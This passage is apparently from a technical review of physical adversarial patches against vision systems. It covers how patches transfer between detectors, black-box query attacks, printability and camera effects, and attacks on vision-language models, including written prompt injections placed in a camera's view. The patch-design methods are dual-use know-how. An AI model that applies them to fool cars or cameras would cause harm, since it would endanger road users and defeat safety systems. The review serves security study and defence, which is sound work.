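| 4 cm | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 7 cm | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 11 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

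A bigger patch also covers more of the object, which could by itself lower the confidence. The experimenters therefore repeated each test with a patch of random noise and accepted a result only if confidence was at least 0.3 higher with the noise than with the adversarial patch. At 16 centimetres, the plant and the bottle failed this check. *Area is all you need* (2023) notes that the size of published patches and their success rates have both grown over the years, so some of the apparent progress in attack methods may come from larger patches.

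An attacker can easily put a patch on their own shirt, but putting one on a road sign is harder because they have to reach the sign without being stopped.

A patch made to work in many scenes loses some effectiveness. Drenkow and colleagues found that a patch optimised for a wide range of rotations became a "jack-of-all-trades, master of none". Position also matters. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with a separate patch for every image and every position. A 6 by 6 pixel patch can sit in 529 places on a 28 by 28 image. Among the images that could be attacked at all, the attack worked in 41 of those places on average, or about 8%. An attacker who can choose the exact spot therefore has a big advantage over one whose patch has to work wherever it lands.

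Universality matters more when a skilled person publishes a patch for others to print than when an attacker targets a single junction. But defenders can also print a published patch, test it and train their models on it.

An attacker risks little by using a visible patch in front of an unattended camera whose footage nobody reviews. Elsewhere, the risk depends on what people look at. A guard who watches a queue directly will recognise a weapon with a sticker on it, but one who examines only what the software flags may never see the weapon if the patch fools the software. This makes the airport example more plausible for a remote surveillance room than for a staffed checkpoint.

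A driver can recognise a stop sign and brake without understanding the sticker on it. If the car brakes for a sign that isn't there, the driver can override it, though perhaps too late to stop the car behind from hitting it. Reviewers look at the evidence afterwards, and a strange pattern on a number plate gives them a reason to investigate. Sharma and colleagues write that humans are seldom involved in most AI-based systems, but people are involved in driver assistance, supervised gates and contested traffic fines.

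Researchers have worked hard to make patches less conspicuous, which suggests that they see visibility as a drawback. Brown and colleagues disguised their patch as a tie-dye peace sign, and it kept much of its power. Doan, Xue and colleagues designed universal patches that look like natural objects. Drenkow and colleagues made semi-transparent patches and devised a measure of obtrusiveness to weigh against success. An attacker could also use a display instead of a sticker. In another study in the USENIX programme, researchers showed adversarial patterns on a commercially available digital number plate. The patterns took up less than 6.2% of the plate and fooled two plate-reading programs and Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model.

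### The patch model has arbitrary limits too

Patch researchers drop the limit on how much each pixel may change, but they usually set other limits instead. The attacker can typically alter only one connected area up to a fixed size, and the experimenter pastes the patch onto a digital image. These conditions don't match very well what an attacker with a printer can do.

The limit on patch size can decide whether an attack succeeds. On handwritten digits, the attacks in *Minority Reports Defense* succeeded 19% of the time with a 4 by 4 patch, close to 50% with 6 by 6 and 80% with 8 by 8. The paper then adopted 5 by 5 for all its datasets because other recent work had used that size for two of them. Using the same size makes results comparable, but it doesn't establish what an attacker could print. On the street, an attacker is limited by the available surface and by what passers-by will tolerate.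 A sticker's share of the picture also changes with its distance from the camera, so one that fills 4% of the view at five metres fills only 1% at ten.

Requiring the patch to be one connected area doesn't reflect a real physical limit either, since anyone who can put up one sticker can usually put up three. A defence that removes a single suspicious region may fail against several small patches.

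Pasting a patch into an image digitally makes the attacker's job easier in some ways. The patch is in perfect focus with its exact colours, and it may float in the sky or cover the object the model is supposed to recognise. Covering a banana with any patch can stop a classifier from labelling it "banana", but will rarely make the label "toaster", so Brown and colleagues' choice of a specific target label guards against mistaking the effect of covering the object for the effect of the patch's pattern. Tests that count any wrong label as a success need a control for this. *Suppress with a Patch* uses white patches of the same size and position, and *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a benchmark for comparing classifiers, uses random patches.

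*REAP* (2023) tests patches more realistically than random pasting does. It contains over 14,000 traffic signs in real photographs, and its software fits each patch to the sign's angle and lighting. Success in simpler digital tests did not predict success in these conditions, and the paper concludes that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. The usual practice of pasting patches cleanly onto digital images can therefore overstate what an attacker can do, though the usual small size limit can understate it.

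### Which attacks count as patches

Reports of fooled cameras often use one name for quite different tricks. An adversarial patch has to be in the scene, cover only part of it, and be optimised to make a model give wrong outputs.

| Case | In the scene? | Optimised? | Adversarial patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed stickers on a road sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designed texture over a whole car | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
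| Shirt with an ordinary stop sign | Yes | No | No |
| Light-bending film over a camera or lidar | No | No | No |
| Plain stripes that upset depth estimates | Yes | No | No, unless someone tunes them |

A textbook from eCampusOntario describes two early attacks on stop signs. In one, the attacker prints stickers and puts them on a real sign. The stickers count as patches, even if there are several, because each covers a limited area and can use any colour. The other attack uses a full-sized poster of a stop sign with changes across its whole surface. A research classifier read the poster as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every tested frame. Because the poster still looks like a stop sign, it is closer to a small perturbation printed on one object than to a patch.

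*Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses textures that cover a whole object, such as a car, because flat patches disturb only a small region of the estimated depth and fail from many viewpoints. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) uses such textures against two-camera depth estimation, including one that blends the target into the background.

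A wrap is optimised in much the same way as a patch, but the attacker needs the car itself and has to cover it in a fitted print. A wrap is best called an adversarial texture, and evidence that stickers are cheap and quick to place does not show that wraps are practical. The wrapped Toyota of August 2026 is one of these whole-object cases.

In 2024 Jason Carr, a video maker in Arizona, stopped several Waymo robotaxis by standing near the road in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it (OECD, *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, 2024). According to CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks*, a car drove on when he hid the shirt or walked away. Some viewers thought the car had stopped only because he was a pedestrian, so he repeated the test from the footpath. Carr guessed that the cars may have mistaken him for a construction worker holding a sign,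 according to Carscoops.

Nobody optimised the shirt to fool a detector, and a detector that finds a stop sign on it is arguably right about what is printed there. The mistake is treating the picture as an instruction to stop. The shirt is equivalent to Brown and colleagues' toaster photograph, which did poorly against classifiers. But a car's software looks for every sign in view, not just the most salient object, so an ordinary picture may be enough for an appearing attack. The case is good evidence that people can fool a deployed car with a print, but no evidence that they need an adversarial patch to do it.

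At VehicleSec in August 2026, Marco Calipari and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich presented an attack that places a clear film over a sensor to bend light by a set angle. The abstract in the USENIX programme reports that shifting the field of view by 20 degrees seriously disrupted camera-based lane detection and lidar-based position tracking, and could send a car into the opposite lane. Object detectors' confidence scores stayed nearly the same, although the detectors put objects in the wrong places. The team tested the film in simulation, in the laboratory and on a research vehicle.

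*Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) calls the film a tape and points out that the attacker has to touch the sensor, though both sensors can be reached from outside the car. Although the title calls it a patch, the film has no pattern and changes nothing in the scene. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between manipulating the scene and manipulating the camera. It classes earlier lens stickers as camera manipulation, even though they have designed patterns. A patch on a sign can affect every car that passes, while film on a lens affects only the car that the attacker has touched.

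**Plain stripes.** Two cameras side by side see an object at slightly different positions, and the software uses the shift between them to work out the distance. In notation adapted from *DepthVanish* (2025), for each pixel $u$ it chooses the shift $s$ with the lowest matching cost $C$:

$$s^{*}(u)=\arg\min_{s} C(u,s)$$

If the surface has a pattern that repeats every $r$ pixels, shifts that differ by a whole number of repeats match about equally well:

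$$C(u,s)\approx C(u,s+nr),\qquad n=\ldots,-1,0,1,\ldots$$

The distance is $fB/s$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the gap between the cameras, and $s$ is the object's shift in pixels between the two images. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, an object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 25 and 35 pixels also match, which would put it at 12 or 8.6 metres.

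Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities found this weakness across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system perceived part of it as close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team says a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. Rampazzi adds that the error can happen without an attacker, since fences and other regular objects also have repeating patterns. The team's proposed defences detect the ambiguity such patterns create instead of training the models on more examples of them.

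Repetition alone does not always work in a small area. *DepthVanish* repeated a pattern inside a patch at 7 metres and got an estimate of 7.1 metres, so it optimised the spacing of the pattern instead. *Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) searched among repeated textures rather than adjusting individual pixels. The title of another version, *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), is more exact, because choosing the texture that causes the largest error is still optimisation. These tuned designs are adversarial patches, but a striped fence is not, nor is a plain checkerboard that someone projects onto a car without fitting it to a model, even if the car brakes in the same way.

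## What the attacker must know about the model

An attacker designs a patch by adjusting its colours to fool a particular model. Most patch papers describe white-box attacks, which use the model's weights, but makers of cars and surveillance products seldom publish their models' weights. An attacker without the weights has to use a similar model, test the product, or do both.

### Five kinds of access

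| What the attacker has | What a patch designer can compute | What the designer loses |
|---|---|---|
| The product's weights | The exact gradient for every patch pixel | Nothing about the model |
| The public model behind the product | The exact gradient for the model before the company trained it further | Whatever the extra training changed |
| A surrogate only | The exact gradient for a different model | Effects peculiar to the surrogate, and any chance to check the patch beforehand |
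| A limited number of test queries | A rough estimate of the gradient, or a ranking of finished patches | Precision, because every estimate uses up queries |
| The product itself | The product's reaction to any pattern, in private | The gradient, and usually the model's confidence scores |

An attacker who has the model's weights needs little computing power to make a patch. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, needed about three and a half hours on one consumer graphics card for each patch against YOLOv10.

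Many companies start from a public model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own data. An attacker who can guess the starting model loses little by not having the fine-tuned version. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) tested this on OpenVLA-7B, a public model that turns camera images and everyday-language instructions into robot movements. A patch designed on the public model almost completely disabled a fine-tuned version on all four types of task, and it also transferred to four variants, each trained on a different set of tasks. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) found that its patches against person detectors all transferred well to retrained copies of the detectors. Neither experiment involved a commercial product, and an attacker would still have to work out which public model to use.

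### Why a patch can transfer

Suppose that a patch is 256 pixels wide and 256 high, which gives it 196,608 colour values. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the attacker's objective on the surrogate, $g_t$ the gradient on the target, and $\varphi$ the angle between them. If the designer changes the patch by a small step of length $\eta$ in the direction of $g_s$, the objective on the target rises by about

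$$\eta\,\|g_t\|\cos\varphi$$

In a white-box attack the two gradients are the same, so $\cos\varphi=1$. Two unrelated directions in 196,608 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in magnitude, so a patch designed on an unrelated model would do almost nothing. If the cosine is 0.1, each step achieves a tenth of what a white-box step would, and thousands of such steps can add up to a working patch. This is only a guide, since the gradients change as the patch does, but it shows that two models don't have to be very similar for a patch to transfer.

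The gradients align partly because the models were trained on the same images. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, cite an earlier experiment in which attacks transferred better between detectors whose training images overlapped more. In their own tests, a plain medium-grey square, which required no optimisation, worsened the performance of all 28 detectors. They suspect this is because training software commonly uses that grey to pad images and fill gaps between them.

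Differences in architecture weaken transfer. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, designed patterns for clothing that hide people from high-mounted cameras. A pattern designed on YOLOv5 hid people from YOLOv2 87% of the time, but patterns designed on YOLO models hid them from the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30% of the time. They attribute the drop to differences in training objectives and in the detection head, the last part of a detector, which turns visual features into boxes and scores. (Another comparison in the paper gives 79% for a pattern designed on YOLOv2 against Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with that range.)

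Most published transfer tests keep the training data the same, which makes them easier than a real attack. The 2026 study of YOLOv10 patches, for example, tried them on 21 other YOLO detectors, all trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs. The study calls this a "gray box" test because of the shared data. Outsiders don't have this advantage against a carmaker that trains on its own road footage.

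The product may also crop, resize or sharpen each picture before the model receives it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that patches optimised on low-resolution photographs usually perform poorly in high-resolution driving scenes. Carlini, in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, lists unknown image processing, unknown architectures and limited queries among the things researchers would face if they attacked real systems.

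To keep a patch from working on only one model, designers commonly optimise it against several surrogates at once, so that features that fool only one of them count for less. They also commonly favour smooth patterns over fine detail, because fine detail tends to exploit quirks of one model.

### Measurements on modern detectors

Early results disagreed on whether patches designed on one detector work against another. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* found that patches designed on YOLO transferred to Faster R-CNN, but patches designed on Faster R-CNN did poorly against YOLO. A year later, *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) found that its YOLOv2 patches did not transfer at all to Fast R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, two relatives of Faster R-CNN. Even against YOLOv3, the next version of the same detector, they succeeded only 10.5% to 13.8% of the time.

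Huang and colleagues tested patterns designed on YOLOv2 against the smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12. The table shows how often each pattern hid a person from YOLOv2 and the share of people each newer detector still found (its recall).

| Pattern | People hidden from YOLOv2 | Recall, YOLOv8 | Recall, YOLOv10 | Recall, YOLOv12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier patterns | 40–69% | 92–98% | 93–98% | 95–98% |
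| AdvReal, a recent rival | 54% | 83% | 86% | 93% |
| AdvSerial | 90% | 64% | 67% | 92% |

The six earlier patterns came from their creators' published files, which anyone could download and print. They hid about half of the people from the detector they were meant for and almost nobody from its successors. The new pattern did much better against YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 but hardly affected YOLOv12, a 2025 model.

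Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) got far stronger results in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. They designed patches on eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN, and tried each patch on all eight. They measured average precision against each detector's own output on clean pictures, so a detector would score 100% without a patch. With a patch, no pairing scored above 45% on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, or above 30% on COCO.

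The two studies probably contradict each other less than they seem to. Yan and colleagues optimised new patches and pasted them digitally onto people in photographs, whereas Huang and colleagues reused old patterns and viewed people from above. The studies also used different measures. Yan and colleagues deliberately encouraged the detector to put boxes in slightly the wrong place, which lowers average precision but may not matter to an operator who only wants to know whether somebody is there. Recall is therefore the better guide to whether a person could slip past a camera.

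Other measurements fall between these extremes. Bayer, Münch and colleagues tried 280 patches on 28 detectors and found that patches designed on larger surrogate models generally transferred better. Patches designed on RT-DETR, the study's only detector from outside the YOLO family, transferred poorly, as did those designed on YOLO-NAS. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports a mean drop of about 0.37 in average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, across several YOLO architectures.

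A patch that wasn't designed to attack a detector has little effect on one. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches carried over from image classification lowered the scores of Faster R-CNN and four recent YOLO models by only 3.0 to 4.4 points out of 100. Adding natural noise to the images increased the drop to between 16 and 21 points, but the comparison doesn't include noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of the drop.

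The same sort of patch may hide almost everyone or almost no one, depending on which detector the product uses and how recent it is. An attacker with only one surrogate model therefore can't reliably estimate how well a patch will work against the product.

### Transformers and vision-language models

Patches still transfer between models after the move to vision transformers, but the move has changed which surrogates are useful. In tests by Huang and colleagues, patterns designed on D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, hid people from YOLO detectors about 74% of the time. Patterns designed on YOLO detectors hid people from D-DETR between 16% and 62% of the time, so an attacker would do better using the transformer as the surrogate.

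Some high success rates against transformers come from patches optimised for the model under attack. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, report rates from 40.04% to 99.97% on four classifiers that decide whether a picture shows a person. They describe this as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they optimised a patch for each transformer separately, so only the design method carried over. The patches were also large, at 30% to 60% of the picture's size. The paper's only example of a patch made for one model working on another is a single picture, where a classifier's confidence that it showed a person fell from 99.35% to 30.28%.

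Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words, and some experimental driving systems use them to choose what the car should do. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested three open models of this kind in the driving simulator CARLA. They put patches on a bus shelter, to make the car ignore a pedestrian, and on a motorway billboard, to make it steer towards a barrier. They measured transfer as a ratio:

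$$\text{transfer rate}=\frac{\text{success on a different model}}{\text{success on the model the patch was designed on}}$$

Transferred patches kept 73% to 91% of their original success rate. In absolute terms, they produced the intended answer in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames during the critical part of the approach, compared with 78.5% to 89.1% on the original model. Patches transferred best between models with related vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the language model. Few developers train such an encoder from scratch, so products that look different may share the part that a patch attacks.

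In *PhysPatch* (2025), Guo, Jia and colleagues attacked commercial models whose weights they didn't have. They designed patches using several public image encoders and inserted them into 992 photographs of driving scenes. They wanted each model's answer to match a target description, in this case one with a stop sign. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of the photographs with GPT-4o, 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. Two earlier patch methods never exceeded 2% on those three models.

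These are the most direct measurements of a patch made without access to a commercial model, although newer models have replaced all three. They overstate what a poster could do, because Guo and colleagues chose the patch's place, shape and content for each photograph. A driver passing a real poster sees it from thousands of slightly different positions.

An attacker may not need to optimise a pattern to fool a model that can read text. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, put written instructions on objects in view of the camera and got ten models to follow them, with success rates of up to 98%. The attack required neither access to the models nor knowledge of the user's question. Plain text is not an adversarial patch, but it makes not having the model's weights much less of an obstacle to attacking this type of system.

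### Designing a patch from test queries

An attacker who can submit pictures to the target and see its confidence scores can estimate the gradient without the weights. The usual method makes small random changes to the patch and checks which of them help. For a patch $q$ and random directions $u_1,\dots,u_N$, the estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[J(q+\sigma u_i)-J(q-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

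Here $J$ is the attacker's score for a patch and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. If a change in one direction raises the score and the opposite change lowers it, the attacker adjusts the patch in the first direction. This method is called natural evolution strategies. Fernandez and colleagues used it with 20 directions, so each step required 40 trial patches.

The estimate is very rough because the bus shelter patch has 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 values, and 20 random directions cover a tiny part of that space. The estimated gradient would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.005 with the true one. A reasonable surrogate could easily do better, so attackers often start from a surrogate's patch and use their queries to improve it. With a limit of 100 queries, the bus shelter attackers could complete two steps of 20 directions each, and fewer if they test each trial patch in more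 than one scene.

Researchers have looked for ways to waste fewer queries. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) divides a fixed number of queries among positioning the patch, adjusting its texture and enlarging it. The method tries positions at random at first, then gradually favours those that have worked. It enlarges the patch only in response to the attack's progress.

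Many products show only a final answer and no scores, so a small improvement to the patch often changes nothing the attacker can see. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) presents an attack for this setting. White-box attacks still succeeded most often in its tests, but its own attack came fairly close to methods with partial access to the model. The targets included BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, all open models from 2023.

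### What outsiders can reach in practice

What companies expose determines how many of these options a real attacker has. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked AI practitioners about this in an anonymous 43-question survey, which ran between April and July 2023. They recruited 271 practitioners through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and 201 of them answered every question.

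In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, 75.5% of respondents said that outsiders could not get the model itself, and 7.7% said that it was public. Outsiders could submit inputs to 39.5% of the systems and freely see the outputs of 49.1%. The most common combination, at 32.8%, was access to both inputs and outputs but not to the model or its training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access. The researchers conclude that the conditions for a white-box attack on a finished model held for 4.1% of respondents, and those for a black-box attack for 34.6%.

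They also compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need.

| Queries allowed or needed | Respondents whose systems allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
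| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few companies set a limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues infer that research assumes too many queries, and they recommend attacks that need fewer than 100. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. In total, 24.1% of respondents have systems that allow more than 1,000 queries, which would permit 10 of the 11 attacks. Attacks that need fewer than 100 queries would also be possible against some of the next 20%.

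These figures cover AI systems in general, and the survey did not report vision systems separately. Only 9.2% of respondents worked for carmakers or their suppliers. More than half had data with at most 1,000 values per example, far fewer than a camera image has, and datasets like ImageNet were uncommon. We therefore can't tell from the survey what share of cameras or cars an outsider could query.

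The word "query" also doesn't fit cameras well. Anyone can submit an input to a street camera by walking past it in a patterned shirt, but only the operator sees whether the software detected them. A practitioner might reasonably report that such a system gives outsiders no access, but the answer given by 7.4%, that outsiders could submit inputs but not see the outputs, fits better. For that case, Grosse and colleagues call for more research on transfer, particularly between models with different training data.

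### Signs that fooled a real car

A car is different from a street camera because an attacker can buy or rent one and watch how it reacts. In an early study of this approach, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics supplier, tested whether altered speed limit signs could fool a commercial sign reader. They had neither its weights nor any details of its architecture or image processing.

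The researchers first trained two classifiers of their own on German speed limit signs to serve as surrogates. They used these to design about 1,500 altered signs, each meant to look like one speed limit to a person and a different one to the classifier. They used only shades of grey for the changes so that the alterations might pass for wear or sun damage.

Printing 1,500 full-sized signs would have been expensive, so the researchers first showed them on a television. They photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away and from a range of angles, then ran the photographs through a third classifier with a different architecture, which stood in for the unknown system in the car. For each altered sign, they calculated how often this classifier misread it, counting only the viewpoints from which the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly. About 100 signs were misread more than 90% of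 the time. The researchers picked some of these by hand, printed them and put them up around a test track in the Negev desert.

The researchers drove past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h, over several laps and at different times of day, and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the signs fooled it. Those that worked did so on almost every lap, so their success was not due to a chance misreading of a single frame. The researchers had expected fewer than 5% to transfer.

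The 40% is the success rate of the signs that passed the screening, and nobody knows how the other 1,400 or so would have done. The researchers also counted signs that made the car's sign reader freeze for about a minute as successes, although they couldn't explain the freezing. They did not name the car. The changes covered the whole surface of each sign rather than a confined patch, and the test included only speed limits, the only signs that most commercial systems of the time could read.

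Even so, the study is good evidence that someone can fool a secret model by designing many candidates on surrogate models and discarding those that fail on a second surrogate. The team used the car only for the final test because its sign reader worked only while the car was moving, so they couldn't park it in front of the television to test candidates. An attacker who owns the product can test attacks in private as often as they like, but each attempt can still require printing a patch and driving the car.

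Optimising a patch with a real camera can help even if the attacker has no access to the target product. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* compares patches optimised against Faster R-CNN in front of a camera with patches optimised digitally. On other detectors, the camera-optimised patches lowered confidence by 52.4% on average and the digital ones by 39.1%, though results for stop signs were mixed.

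### Do white-box results overstate the threat?

Few outsiders have a product's weights, and a patch often loses most of its effect on a model it was not designed for. In nearly all of Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars, the attack failed.

Defenders of white-box testing reply that the weights are often less secret than they seem. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tune models from third parties, and only about a quarter said they use none. If the third-party model is public, an attacker can use it to design a patch and expect much of the effect to carry over to the fine-tuned version, as it did with the robot models. This reply is strong for small companies that build cameras around an open detector, but weaker for large carmakers, which can afford to train their own models. The survey also doesn't show how many of the third-party models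 were public or involved vision.

They add that secrecy is a poor defence, since employees leave and files leak. An outsider who can query a product may also be able to copy it by training a surrogate on its answers, and 35.3% of respondents ran systems that would permit this in principle. Grosse and colleagues warn against basing a security assessment on a query limit, since a company can change it at any time. Secrecy can still make an attack harder, however. Morgulis and colleagues needed three classifiers, 1,500 designs and a test track to find their working signs, whereas someone with the weights could have optimised against the sign reader directly.

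In principle, a white-box test measures the worst case, but in practice it measures the success rate of one attack method, and a better method may beat it. Yan and colleagues found that some detectors lost more accuracy to a patch designed on a different detector than to the patch designed on them. Bayer, Münch and colleagues found the same with YOLO-NAS, which was more vulnerable to patches designed on almost any other architecture than to patches designed on YOLO-NAS itself. Its gradients may be a poor guide for designing patches. A developer who tested YOLO-NAS only with white-box patches, and not also with patches designed on other models, would have concluded that it was safer than it is.

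## Whether a printed patch survives the camera, distance and angle

Even an attacker with the model's weights controls only the patch file. Before the pattern reaches the model, it passes through a printer, a lens, a sensor and several pieces of image-processing software, and most of these steps degrade it.

### From the file to the model's input

A printer cannot produce every colour a screen can show, so strong colours come out duller or shifted. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, reports that a patch optimised only on a computer generally fails once printed. To correct for this, *TRAP* uses a photograph of a printed board of reference colours to train a small neural network, which predicts how each colour in the file will look to the camera. It then optimises the patch with those predicted colours.

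A more common method is to penalise patterns that print badly. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* designs a patch $q$ by minimising

$$L(q)=\max S(q)+0.01\,\mathrm{NPS}(q)+2.5\,\mathrm{TV}(q)$$

Here $S(q)$ is the set of objectness scores the detector gives to a picture containing the patch. The non-printability score, NPS, adds up the distances between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour the printer can reproduce. Total variation, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises the fine detail that printers and cameras tend to lose. In digital tests of strips laid around a car, the patch cut objectness scores by 33% with no TV penalty, by 81% with a TV weight of 1, and by 47% with a weight of 40, which smoothed the pattern until it was almost uniform.

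The surface also distorts the patch, since coated paper reflects glare and cloth creases. Guesmi et al. (2024), in *DAP*, simulated creases while optimising patches for clothing. They report success of up to 82.28% in digital tests and 65% in physical ones, but the two figures come from different detectors, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much physical conditions reduce success.

The *REAP* benchmark approximates lighting by changing each colour value $v$, on a scale from 0 to 1, to $\alpha v+\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, black becomes 0.1 and white becomes 0.6, so the patch keeps only half its contrast. Overexposure does more lasting damage because the camera records colours that reach the sensor's maximum as the same white, and no later processing can separate them.

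A patch covers fewer pixels as it gets farther from the camera. Turning it away from the camera by an angle $\varphi$ multiplies its apparent width by $\cos\varphi$, so at 60 degrees it looks half as wide. Movement and poor focus spread each point of the pattern over several pixels.

Software inside the camera fills in missing colour values, removes noise, sharpens the picture and usually compresses it, which discards more fine detail. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) shows that an attack's success can depend on the camera. Its attacks fooled a classifier through one camera's optics or processor more than 90% of the time but failed through other cameras feeding the same classifier. Wei, Wang and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024) that earlier patch designers overlooked the camera. Wei, Wang and colleagues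 optimised patches against a simulated camera processor while adjusting its settings to weaken the attack. They report that the resulting patches hid people from detectors through two cameras and four smartphones.

Finally, the detector's own software resizes the picture to a fixed input size, which can shrink the patch again.

Designers compensate for most of these changes with expectation over transformation, which optimises a patch's average performance over random sizes, rotations and brightness levels. This method prepares the patch only for changes the designer simulated, and how well it does so depends on how closely the simulation matches reality. Designers can instead print and photograph the pattern during the optimisation, as Xu and colleagues did with their faint perturbations.

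### A patch seen from the air

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the clearest failures of printed patches. The researchers fixed patches 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide to the roof of a Jeep in the Californian desert and laid others along its route. A drone filmed 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres) and all but one at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The researchers ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage and could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". They suggest that the real-world threat from adversarial examples "may be overstated".

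A short calculation shows how little of the pattern the drone could record. If a camera's picture is $N$ pixels wide and takes in an angle $\theta$ from side to side, a patch of width $W$ at distance $d$ covers

$$n=\frac{W\,N}{2d\tan(\theta/2)}$$

pixels across. Hartnett and colleagues don't give the lens's field of view, so suppose it was 70 degrees. At 120 metres, the patch would be about 14 pixels wide, and at 30 metres about 55. The smaller of the two patch files for each detector was 160 pixels wide, so from 120 metres each recorded pixel would average a block of roughly 12 by 12 pixels from the file. If the detector's software then shrank the frame to 640 pixels wide, fewer than 5 pixels would remain.

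Printing alone did not stop the patches from working. When Hartnett and colleagues photographed them close up with a phone, the detectors reported many false objects on them, as intended. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage worked too. The researchers suspect the main problem was scale. In one digital test, shrinking either the patch or the background to 89.5% of its size eliminated the effect.

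This explanation also makes the study weaker evidence that patches fail in general. One of the detectors was trained on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. A 160-pixel patch designed on those images corresponds to a square 48 metres wide, but the team printed it 40 times smaller. They tried random resizing on only one patch, varying its size between half and double, and saw no improvement. The satellite detector was also inaccurate, with a mean average precision of 0.05 out of 1, compared with 0.28 for the winner of a competition on the same data. The study is good evidence that a patch designed for one scale fails at another, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who knows roughly how large the patch will appear.

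Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, had tested an attacker of that sort. Their roof patch was 1.19 by 0.84 metres, about as wide as the desert ones, but they filmed from 40 metres up a building and from a drone at 60 metres. They optimised it on 780 photographs of one site and 500 of the other, scaling it to roughly its true size in each photograph and varying its rotation, brightness, contrast and noise. In their published examples, the objectness scores of two cars with roof patches fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. The score of a third car, with printed strips on the ground around it, fell from 0.914 to 0.288. The detector would miss all three at the 0.5 threshold they used on clean pictures.

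Averages over the video frames also show a strong effect, and they are less likely to exaggerate an attack than examples chosen for a paper. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* credits its table of physical results to Du and colleagues. Roof patches left cars with 20% to 34% of their usual score on the side street and 21% to 75% in the car park. Strips on the ground left cars with 43% and 75%, although they had beaten the roof patch in digital tests. Unlike a roof patch, which moves with the car, the strips have to line up with it.

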